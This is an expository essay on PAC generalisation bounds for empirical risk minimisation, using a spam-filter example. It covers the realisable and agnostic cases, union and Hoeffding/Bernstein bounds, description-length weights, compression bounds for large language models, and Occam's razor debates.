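# PAC Generalisation Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimisation under Distribution Shift and Misspecification

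## Learning from examples and what a PAC bound promises

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of rules chosen from data, and mainly of how well they do on new cases. Many of its results are PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds. A PAC bound is an upper limit on a learned rule's error that holds with high probability. Its size depends mainly on the number of training examples and the number of rules the learner had to choose from. The usual proof assumes that later cases come from the same source as the training examples and that at least one candidate rule makes no errors. Both assumptions often fail in practice. How much worse the bound becomes depends on which assumption fails and how, and in some cases no amount of extra data will fix it.

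### The message filter

Suppose a company wants a filter that blocks unwanted messages. It has 10,000 old messages, each of which a person has marked "block" or "pass". An engineer has written a program with twenty on/off switches. One switch, for example, decides whether an unknown link counts against a message. Each setting of the switches gives a different filter, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible filters. Learning here means using the marked messages to pick one of these filters.

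An *example* is a pair of an input x, the message, and a label y, "block" or "pass". A *rule* is a function h that assigns a label to every possible input. Most of the literature calls a rule a hypothesis and the set of candidate rules the hypothesis class H, which contains |H| rules. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. For the filter, the natural choice is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. When the label is a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, the task is called regression, and the usual loss is the squared difference between prediction and truth.

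The training messages come from a probability distribution P over pairs of messages and labels, the *training distribution*. The messages that the filter meets later come from the *test distribution* Q, which may or may not equal P. The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss under a named distribution. With zero-one loss that is simply its probability of error:

R_P(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from P,

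and R_Q(h) is the same thing with Q in place of P.

A filter's risk depends on the distribution over which it is measured. Suppose some messages are of kind B (written, for instance, in a language that few early customers used) and the rest are of kind A. Kind B makes up 5% of P, so about 500 of the 10,000 training messages, and all of Q. Only this share differs between P and Q, since kind B messages look the same under both and people label them the same way. A filter that mislabels 1% of kind A and 30% of kind B then has a risk of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245 under P and 0.30 under Q.

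The engineer cannot compute either number, because nobody knows P or Q. The engineer can compute the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss on the training sample. For example, a filter that mislabels 245 of the 10,000 training messages has an empirical risk of 0.0245. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing a rule in H with the lowest empirical risk. A rule with zero empirical risk is *consistent*.

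ERM can fail completely. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe a visitor to an island who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. One rule returns the recorded verdict for any papaya identical to one in the sample and "not tasty" for every other. Its empirical risk is zero, but half of all papayas in the example are tasty, so its risk is 1/2, no better than a coin toss. The remedy is to fix a limited class H before looking at the data, as the engineer did with the twenty switches.

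Sutherland (2025) observes in the lecture notes *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* that every class used in practice is finite, because a computer stores its rules in bounded memory. A finite class can still be enormous, and a 100-megabyte image classifier has 2^800,000,000 possible settings. The bounds depend on the natural logarithm of the class size, which is about 555 million for the image classifier and 13.86 for the message filter.

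### Two tolerances

No method can guarantee a perfect rule, for two reasons. The first is that the sample may be unlucky. If 70% of the island's papayas are tasty and the visitor tastes three, all three will be bad with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. ERM may then choose the rule that no papaya is tasty, which is wrong for 70% of papayas. A larger sample makes this less likely but never impossible. The second reason is that even a representative sample is finite and leaves out fine detail. A type of message that turns up once in a million will be absent from 10,000 training messages about 99 times in 100, and the chosen filter may well mislabel it.

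A PAC statement allows for an unlucky sample through the *failure probability* δ (the "probably") and for a missed detail through the *target error* ε (the "approximately"). The original definition assumes that the test distribution is P itself and that some rule in H has zero risk under P. H is then PAC learnable if there is a learning method, and a number n(ε, δ) for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, such that for every such P, the method, given at least n(ε, δ) independent examples from P, returns a rule whose risk under P is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

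The required number of examples depends on ε, δ and H, but not on P. The engineer can therefore rely on the guarantee without knowing how messages arise, provided the conditions on P hold. However, the number must be large enough for the hardest P that meets those conditions.

Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, remarks that computer scientists tend to ask how many examples are needed to reach a given error, while statisticians ask how much error remains after a given number of examples, and that these two ways of using the definition are equivalent. The statisticians' form is more convenient for the filter because the sample size is n = 10,000 and the company accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.05, so the unknown is ε.

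The idea goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) asked for a procedure whose output "with high likelihood closely approximates" the rule to be learned. He used a single parameter to bound both the error and the probability of failure, and noted that two independent parameters would be more precise. He also required the procedure to run in a feasible number of steps. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set this requirement aside to treat the number of examples separately. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces the name "pac-learning" to Angluin and Laird in 1988.

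Valiant's example is an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S types. A random sample succeeds if the types missing from it together make up less than 1% of the urn. Valiant proved that 2 × 100 × (S + ln 100) draws are enough to succeed with probability above 99%, whatever the proportions of the types. For ten types, that is roughly 2,900 draws.

### What is random

The 5% failure probability limits the chance of drawing a training sample that leads the engineer to a filter with risk above ε. It is not the share of messages that the filter will get wrong, which ε limits, or the share of bad rules in H. It is also not the probability that the company's particular filter is bad, because once the engineer has chosen a filter, its risk under P is a fixed number, either above ε or not.

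If 1,000 companies each collect their own 10,000 messages from the same P and run ERM over the same twenty switches, the bound guarantees that on average at most 50 of them will end up with a filter whose risk under P exceeds ε. A company cannot tell from this guarantee whether it is one of them. If its sample was one message repeated 10,000 times, it would have good reason to think so, but the 5% bound on the procedure's failure rate would still be correct.

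The step from "this procedure rarely fails" to "this filter is probably good" needs its own argument. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel to the earlier paper of the same name, mentions two candidates from the history of statistics. The first, in the style of Ronald Fisher, is that either the filter is good or something exceptional has happened, and we dismiss the exception. The second, in the style of Jerzy Neyman, treats the guarantee as a policy, so that a company that always acts on it will go wrong only a small fraction of the time. Sterkenburg leaves the matter open but accepts guarantees of this type as a justification for ERM. That seems reasonable for an engineer who will build many filters, but less so for one who will build a single filter and never check it.

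### The union bound

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likens a PAC bound to a confidence interval, with a random dataset and a fixed hypothesis. The comparison is exact if someone picks the rule before collecting the data. The rule's losses on the training messages are then independent draws, and their average approaches the risk under P as the sample grows. But ERM's choice of rule depends on every message in the sample, so, as Sutherland points out, the chosen rule's losses on those messages are no longer independent of one another.

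A filter that labels twenty different messages by tossing a fair coin gets them all right with probability 2^-20, about one in a million. Among 2^20 such filters with independent tosses, on average one gets all twenty right, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. ERM would then select a filter with no errors on these messages, but its risk would be 1/2.

To cover a choice made after the fact, the bound has to hold for all the candidates at once. The standard tool for this is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For two events A and B,

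Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B).

Let A be the event that filter 1's empirical risk is much lower than its risk under P, and let B be the same event for filter 2. Suppose A has probability 0.03 and B has probability 0.02. Then the probability that at least one of these events happens is at most 0.05. It is exactly 0.05 if the two never happen together, 0.03 + 0.02 − 0.0006 = 0.0494 if they are independent, and 0.03 if B happens only when A does.

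The union bound holds however the events depend on each other. This is useful because two filters that differ in one switch will agree on most messages, so their errors are dependent. But ignoring that dependence also makes the bound loose. Sutherland notes that it treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter as if they were wholly separate. Spreading a total failure probability of 0.05 evenly over the message filter's 1,048,576 rules allows each rule about 4.8 × 10^-8.

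### Equal distributions and a perfect rule

The definition of PAC learnability contains two unrelated assumptions. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023), a short introduction, points out both.

Suppose the training distribution P and the test distribution Q are the same. Skalse notes that an input that is improbable in training is then also improbable in the test. Whatever the sample left out is rare under P, so errors on it add little to the target error as long as it stays rare. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) compares this to a student whose exam contains only types of problem that came up in class. The comparison can break down for spam filters, because spammers change their methods to get past them.

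A learning problem is *realisable* if some rule in H has zero risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that this holds in many practical tasks. Two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, and two customers can receive the same newsletter when only one of them wants it, so no filter that looks only at the message can be right for both. *Agnostic* PAC learning drops the assumption of realisability, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit David Haussler with stating it formally in 1992. It limits the *excess risk*, which is the chosen rule's risk minus that of the best rule in H, instead of the risk itself. If the best filter in H errs on 10% of messages, a learner that finds one with 11% error has met a target of ε = 0.01, even if 11% is too high for the company.

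*Distribution shift* means that Q differs from P, so the assumption of equal distributions fails. *Covariate shift* is the special case in which the distribution of the inputs (also called covariates) changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. The message filter is an example, because only the mix of messages changes. Kind B is twenty times as common in the test as in training, and ratios like this determine how much extra data the shift requires. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two further types. Under *label shift*, the labels change in frequency while the inputs that go with each label look the same as before, as when spam becomes twice as common but the spam messages are of the same kind. Under *concept shift*, the relation between input and label changes, as when customers start to want newsletters that they used to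 reject.

A problem is *misspecified* when no rule in H has zero risk or, in regression, when H does not contain the true function. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which later authors cite for covariate shift, already dealt with both a model that might be wrong and a sample that differed from the population. Yet Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, judged that theorists understood misspecification well without shift, but that their understanding of the two together was still "fairly immature".

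When P and Q differ, we must say which distribution a filter is perfect under. A filter that is right on all of kind A and wrong on all of kind B has a risk of 0.05 under P and 1 under Q. If P had contained no messages of kind B, the same filter would have been perfect under P and wrong on every message under Q, and no number of training messages from P would have revealed the problem.

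## Same distribution, and a rule with zero error exists

The easiest case keeps both classical assumptions. In the message filter example, customers keep receiving the same mix of messages, with 5% of kind B, and at least one of the 2^20 filters labels every message correctly. The bound takes a few lines to derive, and most later cases change one of those lines.

### The derivation

A rule is *bad* if its risk under P exceeds a target error ε. We want to know how likely ERM is to return a bad rule.

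Some rule in H has zero risk, so it makes no errors on the training sample. The lowest empirical risk in H is therefore zero, and ERM returns a consistent rule. So ERM can return a bad rule only if at least one bad rule gets all n training examples right.

Take a single bad rule h, chosen before anyone sees the sample. It labels one random example correctly with probability 1 − R_P(h), which is less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so these probabilities multiply:

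Pr(h gets all n examples right) < (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn).

The second inequality holds because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε). Nobody knows which rules are bad, but there are at most |H| of them, so by the union bound

Pr(some bad rule gets all n examples right) ≤ |H| e^(−εn).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives

ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of ERM's rule under P is at most ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n. Solving for n shows that n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples suffice for a chosen ε.

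Cuzzolin (2024) writes out the same proof in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, but a footnote mistakenly describes the probability over training samples as a measure on the set of rules.

For the message filter, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.00, so ε = 16.86/10,000 = 0.0017. With probability at least 95%, the engineer's filter mislabels at most 0.17% of messages. If the company accepted 1% error, 1,686 training messages would be enough.

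A filter with a risk of 1% gets all of 100 messages right with probability 0.37 and all of 1,000 messages right with probability 0.000043. Multiplying the second probability by the number of filters, 1,048,576, gives 45, which is useless as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1. At 1,686 messages, the product is just below 0.05.

The required number of examples n depends on the class size only through its logarithm, so adding candidates raises n slowly. Doubling |H| adds ln 2/ε examples, which is 69 at a target error of 1%. The engineer would need 69 more messages for a twenty-first switch, whatever the switch does. Twenty more switches, which square the number of filters, would raise the requirement from 1,686 to 3,073. The failure probability also enters through a logarithm, so cutting it from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only 461 examples. The target error has a larger effect, and halving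 ε doubles n.

The union bound is loose, and the derivation adds further slack by giving every bad rule the survival chance of a rule that is only just bad. A filter that mislabels 30% of messages gets 100 of them right with probability 3 × 10^-16, but it counts as much in the sum as a filter that mislabels 1%. The chosen filter's error is probably below 0.0017, but the formula does not give the size of the difference.

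### What zero training errors contribute

Realisability appears in the proof only once, in the step where ERM finds a consistent rule. Nothing after that step depends on it. What the later steps establish is that, for any distribution P, with probability at least 1 − δ,

every rule in H with zero empirical risk has a risk under P of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If the class is realisable, this bound covers any rule ERM returns. If the class is misspecified, the same 1/n bound applies whenever ERM finds a consistent rule, which it may not. This matters in practice because the engineer can count the chosen filter's errors on the training messages but can never verify that a perfect filter exists.

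If the best of the 2^20 filters mislabels one message in 10,000, the class is misspecified, but that filter still has a 0.37 probability of labelling all 10,000 training messages correctly. When it does, the company has a consistent filter and can use the 0.0017 bound as if the class were realisable.

The 5% is a share of samples, so the share of bad rules among the perfect fits can be much higher. If people had marked the messages by tossing coins, every filter would have a risk of 1/2, so any filter that fit the sample perfectly would be bad. The bound would still hold, because the chance that one of the 2^20 filters matches 10,000 coin tosses is at most 2^-9980. How much a company should trust a perfect fit depends on how plausible it was beforehand that the class contained a good filter, which the formula does not include.

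This argument applies only to rules with zero training error. The probability that a rule makes no training errors falls as e^(−εn), whereas the standard inequality for a rule that does make errors has ε² in the exponent, which leads to the slower 1/√n rate of the next case.

The class must also be fixed before the data arrive. If an engineer finds that no filter fits, adds switches until one does, and then puts the final class size into the formula, that size undercounts the search. The discussion of unequal shares below shows how to count it properly.

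### Where the result comes from, and how far one could improve it

Valiant's 1984 paper treated particular classes of logical formulas. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth gave the general argument for finite classes in 1987, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) credits them with the theorem. The survey states it for any procedure that always returns a rule from H agreeing with the sample, and H need not be the class the true rule comes from. If every rule in H can be described in at most ℓ bits, then ln|H| is at most ℓ ln 2, and (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. The filters need 20 bits each, one per switch. Haussler restated the result in 1988 in terms of the *version space*, the set of all rules that agree with the sample. With probability at least 1 − |H|e^(−εn), no bad rule is left in that set, and this holds without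 assuming realisability.

The formula is useless for an infinite class, where ln|H| is infinite. The usual substitute for ln|H| is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number d of inputs that the rules in H can label in all 2^d possible ways. For example, suppose a filter blocks every message whose spam score exceeds a cut-off, which may be any real number. There are infinitely many such filters, but their VC dimension is 1, because no cut-off blocks the lower-scoring of two messages and passes the higher-scoring one. On a sample of n messages, rules differ only in the labels they give those messages, and by Sauer's lemma the number of different labellings grows at most like n^d, instead of doubling with every example. Blumer and colleagues used this in 1989 to prove that, for some constant K, (K × d/ε) × ln(1/(δε)) examples are enough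 for every consistent rule to have a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson and colleagues take this theorem as their starting point. The VC dimension can also help with finite classes. It is never more than log2|H|, since labelling d inputs in every way takes 2^d rules, and it may be far less. With 2^20 possible cut-offs, the finite-class formula still gives 1,686 examples for 1% error. But a consistent cut-off can have a risk above 1% only if no training message scored in the strip that holds 1% of messages just above the right cut-off, or in the similar strip just below it. The probability of that is at most 2e^(−0.01n), so 369 examples suffice.

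Goldberg and colleagues describe another way to bound the error for infinite classes, which Littlestone and Warmuth worked out in 1986. For example, a filter might give each message two scores and block the messages that fall inside some rectangle. From any sample consistent with such a rule, we keep only the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest blocked messages. The smallest rectangle containing those four classifies the whole sample correctly, so the remaining examples serve as a test set on which it makes no errors. The union bound then runs over the roughly 4.2 × 10^14 ways of choosing at most four examples out of 10,000. The natural logarithm of that number is 33.7, which gives an error bound of 0.0037.

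No learning method improves on ERM's 1/n rate for all P. Let P produce one common message with probability just under 99% and one rare message with probability just over 1%, and let H contain rules that label the rare message either way. A sample of n messages misses the rare one with probability about 0.99^n. The method must then guess its label, and whichever label it favours, there is a P for which the guess is wrong and the risk exceeds 1%. Keeping the probability of missing the rare message below 5% takes about 300 examples. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that in general every method needs a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the worst case, where d is the VC dimension. Only the ln|H| term can shrink, and only when d is well below log2|H|.

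### Sharing the failure probability unequally

The proof gives each rule the same share of the failure probability, δ/|H|. Nothing in the union bound requires equal shares. Before seeing the data, give each rule h a weight w(h) such that the weights add up to at most 1, and let rule h use up w(h)δ. Define a separate target error for each rule,

ε(h) = (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If the risk of h exceeds ε(h), then h gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−ε(h)n), which equals w(h)δ. Summing over all rules, the probability that any such h gets every example right is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent rule h has risk at most ε(h). Equal weights of 1/|H| give the earlier formula. Unequal weights can also cover a countably infinite class, because infinitely many positive numbers can add up to 1.

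An engineer who expects a good filter to have few switches on might split the total weight equally among the 21 possible numbers of switches on, then split each share equally among the filters with that number on. A filter with two switches on has weight 1/(21 × 190), and its bound at n = 10,000 is 0.0011. One with ten switches on has weight 1/(21 × 184,756) and a bound of 0.0018. Equal weights gave a bound of 0.0017, so the new weights give a smaller bound if the consistent filter has few switches on and at worst a slightly larger one if it does not.

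Weights also correct the error of the engineer who keeps adding switches. The engineer reserves half the failure probability for the 20-switch class, a quarter for the 21-switch class, and so on. If a consistent filter first appears at 23 switches, the bound on its error is 0.0022. This bound holds however long the search lasts, provided that the shares were fixed beforehand.

A common way to choose weights is by *description length*. If each rule has its own bit string, in a code where no string is the beginning of another, then by Kraft's inequality the numbers 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as weights. A rule with an ℓ-bit description has ln(1/w(h)) = ℓ ln 2, so rules with shorter descriptions get smaller bounds.

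### Why neural networks need compression

For a neural network, counting the parameter settings gives no useful bound. Sutherland's 100-megabyte image classifier has ln|H| of about 555 million. With a million training images and no errors on any of them, the formula gives ε = 555, which is called a *vacuous* bound because a probability of error cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing at most 20% error would take 2.8 billion images. Sutherland's own figure is 28 billion, from a bound that does not assume a perfect fit.

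Description length can give a tighter bound than parameter count, because a trained network may have a much shorter description than the list of its parameters. The most effective version describes only what training changed. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model can treat that model as part of the code, fixed in advance, so the description length includes only the bits of the update and not the model's billions of parameters.

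*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used compression to get the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with more than 800 million parameters. It counted each training document as one example, which kept n small and forced heavy compression. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. That paper counted each token (a word or piece of a word) as an example and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so the multiplication step in the proof above no longer works and must be replaced. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies compression to models that learn from automatically checked answers,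 and its complexity term again covers only the update.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives the clearest numbers. A judge here is a language model that labels another model's outputs as safe or unsafe, much like the message filter. PAC-Bayes bounds compare a distribution over rules chosen after seeing the data with one fixed beforehand. If the later distribution puts all its probability on a single rule h, the penalty is ln(1/w(h)), the same as in the weighted union bound. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls it a common misconception that such bounds cannot cover a single network with fixed parameters.

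Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five judges by training *adaptors*, small sets of parameters added to a frozen model. On the largest of their four datasets, with about 300,000 examples, ordinary adaptors took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. At 0.8 million bits the zero-error formula gives 1.8, so the bound would be vacuous even for a judge that made no mistakes. They then made the adaptors much smaller. One example has a single trainable number for each of the model's 32 layers, rounded to two bits, plus one 16-bit scale shared by all the layers, for a total of 80 bits. With the most compressed adaptors, the bounds on the large dataset fell to between 0.169 and 0.226, but test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary adaptors.

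Most of what remains in those bounds is the judges' training error. The 80-bit adaptor needs 91 bits once its code also records its length. For a judge with no training errors, that would give a bound of 0.0002 on the large dataset and 0.08 on the smallest, which has 792 examples. Compression has almost removed the part of the bound that comes from choosing among rules, so tighter bounds now depend mainly on more accurate judges.

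These guarantees require the frozen model to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. If the model had already been trained on some of them, its weights would not be fixed in advance. All four datasets are benchmarks that predate the study, so each base model's training data needs to be checked for overlap. The bound must also account for choices made along the way, so Lamb and colleagues add bits for selecting the best of several levels of rounding, just as the engineer above must account for extra switches.

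### Does the bound justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. In their 1987 paper "Occam's Razor", Blumer and colleagues concluded that the hypotheses it yields "with high probability will be predictive of future observations". This is because there are fewer than 2^(k+1) strings of at most k bits, so few rules have short descriptions, and it is unlikely that any wrong rule in so small a set will fit a large sample by luck.

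Sterkenburg collects the objections in the first of the two papers on the razor. Judea Pearl noticed in 1978 that simplicity plays only an incidental part. The calculation uses the number of rules in the class, so any other class of the same size would give the same result. Daniel Herrmann illustrated this in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which picks from a small class of deliberately complicated rules and has the same guarantee. For the filter, a thousand settings drawn at random last year have the same guarantee as the thousand with the shortest descriptions, since ln 1,000 is 6.9 for both.

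Description length also depends on the language, so even the most convoluted filter has a one-bit name in a code designed around it. (The "grue" puzzle, which belongs with shifts in unused features, relies on the same dependence.) Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David present the description-length bound as a formal justification of Occam's razor, but immediately add, in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The bound requires choosing the language before seeing the sample.

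Sterkenburg thinks a case for simplicity can still be made if simplicity is a property of classes rather than single rules. The VC dimension measures how many patterns a class can fit, which is a reasonable sense of "complex", and it does not depend on how the rules are written down. It can differ from other measures of complexity, such as the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but as classifiers they have infinite VC dimension, because a suitable α can fit any labelling of some arbitrarily large sets of points. Sterkenburg argues that a learning guarantee requires a class of low VC dimension and that one should want the guarantee, so one should keep the class simple.

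The first premise is a theorem. The argument can fail at the second, as Sterkenburg admits, because following it to its conclusion means choosing a class with only one rule. For the filter, a class of one would bring the bound at n = 10,000 down to 0.0003. But the bound applies only if that one filter makes no errors on the training messages, and a filter picked blindly will almost certainly make some. The engineer has to use prior knowledge of messages to keep the class large enough to contain a good filter, and learning theory doesn't help with that. Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the results apply if we happen to have chosen a small class that fits, but give no guidance on how to choose it.

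The sequel answers part of this objection with *structural risk minimisation*. The learner arranges a very rich class as a sequence of simpler ones, assigns weights to them in advance, and picks the rule with the smallest sum of empirical risk and a penalty, which grows with the VC dimension of the rule's class and shrinks with that class's weight. Sterkenburg proves that ERM cannot give the corresponding guarantee when the rich class has infinite VC dimension. Structural risk minimisation can, whichever sequence the learner starts from and whether or not the truth is simple. The learner then prefers simpler classes to some degree in order to get a guarantee, without making any claim about the world. Sterkenburg concedes that no theorem rules out a quite different method with similar guarantees, and that the size of the guarantee still depends on how well the chosen sequence suits the problem.

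In the zero-error case, a perfect fit is strong evidence for a rule when the candidate rules were few and chosen before anyone saw the data. If a company had committed to a single very complicated filter last year and it then labelled 10,000 new messages correctly, the evidence for it would be as strong as for a simple filter tested the same way.

The same distinction settles part of a current dispute about neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that large networks generalise because they combine a very flexible class with a bias towards rules of low *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces them. Nobody can compute that length, so researchers use ordinary compression programs as stand-ins. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to call one such program a proxy for a universal standard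 of simplicity, since any runnable predictor uses some particular computable code. This objection does not affect the bounds of Lamb and colleagues, which need only a code fixed before the sample is drawn, but it weakens the explanation of why networks succeed. If a particular code gives successful networks short descriptions, that reflects how well the code suits the data, and the union bound holds equally for codes that suit it badly.

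## Same distribution, and every rule makes errors

Suppose the test distribution is still P, but even the best of the 2^20 filters mislabels 10% of messages. The company can then aim only for a small excess risk.

### How a sample misleads ERM

In the previous proof, ERM could return a bad rule only if that rule made no training errors. Now the best filter makes about 1,000 errors on the 10,000 training messages, and ERM can choose a worse filter that happens to make fewer. For example, a filter with a risk of 11% might make 1,040 errors while the best one makes 1,050. Both counts are within two standard deviations of their expected values. The new proof therefore has to bound how much a filter's empirical risk can differ from its risk under P.

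For a single rule fixed in advance, *Hoeffding's inequality* does this. If n independent numbers between 0 and 1 have mean μ, then

Pr(|their average − μ| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

At n = 10,000, the chance that one particular filter's empirical risk is off by more than 0.03 is at most 3 × 10^-8.

Dekel and Andrew (2011), in *Finite Hypothesis Classes*, warn against applying the inequality directly to the rule that ERM picks. Besides the dependence between that rule's losses, there is a bias. ERM picks a filter partly because the sample flattered it, so its empirical risk tends to understate its true risk. The remedy is to cover every rule in H with the union bound:

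Pr(some rule in H is off by more than t) ≤ 2|H|e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives t = sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)), which is 0.030 for the message filter.

Suppose every rule is within t. Write R̂ for empirical risk, ĥ for ERM's choice and h* for the rule in H with the lowest risk under P. Then

R_P(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + t ≤ R̂(h*) + t ≤ R_P(h*) + 2t.

The outer steps hold because every rule is within t, and the middle one because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk. So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

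R_P(ĥ) − R_P(h*) ≤ 2t = sqrt(2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / n).

Krishnamurthy (2017) proves the bound in this form in *Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs*. For losses between 0 and c instead of 0 and 1, the bound is c times as large.

For the message filter, the bound on excess risk is 0.059, so if the best filter errs on 10% of messages, the chosen one errs on at most 15.9%. Reducing this bound to 1% takes about 351,000 messages, compared with 1,686 for 1% error when a perfect filter existed. Halving the target now quadruples the number of messages needed. That number still depends on the class size only through its logarithm, but at a target of 1%, adding a twenty-first switch requires about 13,900 more messages, compared with 69 before.

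The company doesn't know the best filter's risk, but the first step of the chain bounds the chosen filter's risk without it. If the chosen filter made 1,050 training errors, its risk under P is at most 0.105 + 0.030, or 13.5%.

Sutherland shows that only two kinds of event matter: some rule looks better on the sample than it is, or the best rule looks worse than it is. The bound therefore has to cover |H| + 1 events instead of 2|H|, which slightly reduces the number of messages needed, from 351,000 to 337,000.

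A larger class may contain a better filter, but it also loosens the bound. With forty switches instead of twenty, the bound on excess risk at n = 10,000 rises from 0.059 to 0.079, so the extra switches improve the guarantee only if they lower the best filter's risk by more than two percentage points. Krishnamurthy connects this trade-off to a *no free lunch* theorem. For any learning method, and any n up to half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution that some function labels perfectly but on which the method's risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof takes 2n equally likely inputs with arbitrary labels. The sample misses at least half of these inputs, and the method can only guess the labels of the missing ones. Every method therefore has to restrict H, and any restriction may exclude the good rules.

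### Between the two rates

A jump from 1,686 messages to 351,000 looks odd if the best filter's risk merely moves from zero to one in a million. The jump comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable losses possible. A zero-one loss with risk p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01. *Bernstein's inequality* takes the variance σ² into account. For n independent numbers between 0 and 1,

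Pr(their average exceeds μ by more than t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2σ² + 2t/3)),

and the same holds for falling short. Put λ = ln((|H| + 1)/δ), which is 16.86 for the filter. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most sqrt(2R_P(h)λ/n) + 2λ/(3n), and the best rule's empirical risk exceeds its risk by at most the same expression. Now run the three-step comparison again with these gaps. The unknown risk of ĥ appears on both sides, and solving the quadratic inequality gives, after rounding the last constant up,

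R_P(ĥ) − τ ≤ sqrt(8τλ/n) + 5λ/n,

where τ is the best rule's risk under P. At τ = 0 only the 1/n term remains. At any fixed τ above zero, the square-root term takes over once n is large enough.

| Best filter's risk τ | Bound on excess risk at n = 10,000 | Messages for 1% excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.045 | 151,000 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 27,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.012 | 12,500 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 8,400 |

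The figure in the last row is five times worse than the 1,686 from the zero-error proof, because this argument also covers rules that make errors. At n = 10,000, the Hoeffding bound is the smaller of the two when the best filter errs on more than about 18% of messages. The lecture notes *Fast Rates 1* use the same two inequalities to explain why some problems have rates faster than 1/√n.

### Two coins

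In general, neither a better proof nor a better method can remove the square root. Suppose every message is the same newsletter and H contains two filters, one that passes it and one that blocks it. Each customer's label is then a toss of a slightly biased coin, with either 50.5% or 49.5% of customers wanting the newsletter. Picking the wrong filter gives an excess risk of one percentage point.

In n tosses, the count of the more likely label exceeds n/2 by 0.005n on average, with a standard deviation of about √n/2. The excess grows like n and the noise like √n, so the excess stands out only when n is of the order of 1/0.01². With 1,686 labels, the majority label is the wrong choice about a third of the time, and getting that below 5% takes roughly 27,000 labels. Choosing the majority label is the best possible method here, since a method that favours one label does worse when the other is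 more likely. The Hoeffding bound for a class of two gives 87,600 labels, about three times too many, but its dependence on the target error is right.

When a perfect rule exists, one error is enough to eliminate another rule, so the learner doesn't have to compare noisy error rates, and the error bound shrinks faster as the sample grows.

With d kinds of newsletter, each with its own nearly fair coin and its own switch, each coin gets only about n/d of the tosses, so the number of examples needed grows to the order of d/ε². The *VC dimension* of this class, the measure of class size from the zero-error case, is d. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives the number of examples that agnostic learning needs in the worst case as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², up to a constant factor.

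### Where the agnostic model comes from

Kearns, Schapire and Sellie introduced the term "agnostic" in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994). They chose it because its root means "not known" and because, in their model, designers of learning methods give up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. The model is close to Haussler's (1992), which rested on decision theory and *uniform convergence*, meaning that the empirical risks of all rules in H are close to their true risks at once. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie added a "touchstone" class, the set of rules used to judge the learner, which may be smaller than the set from which the learner picks its answer.

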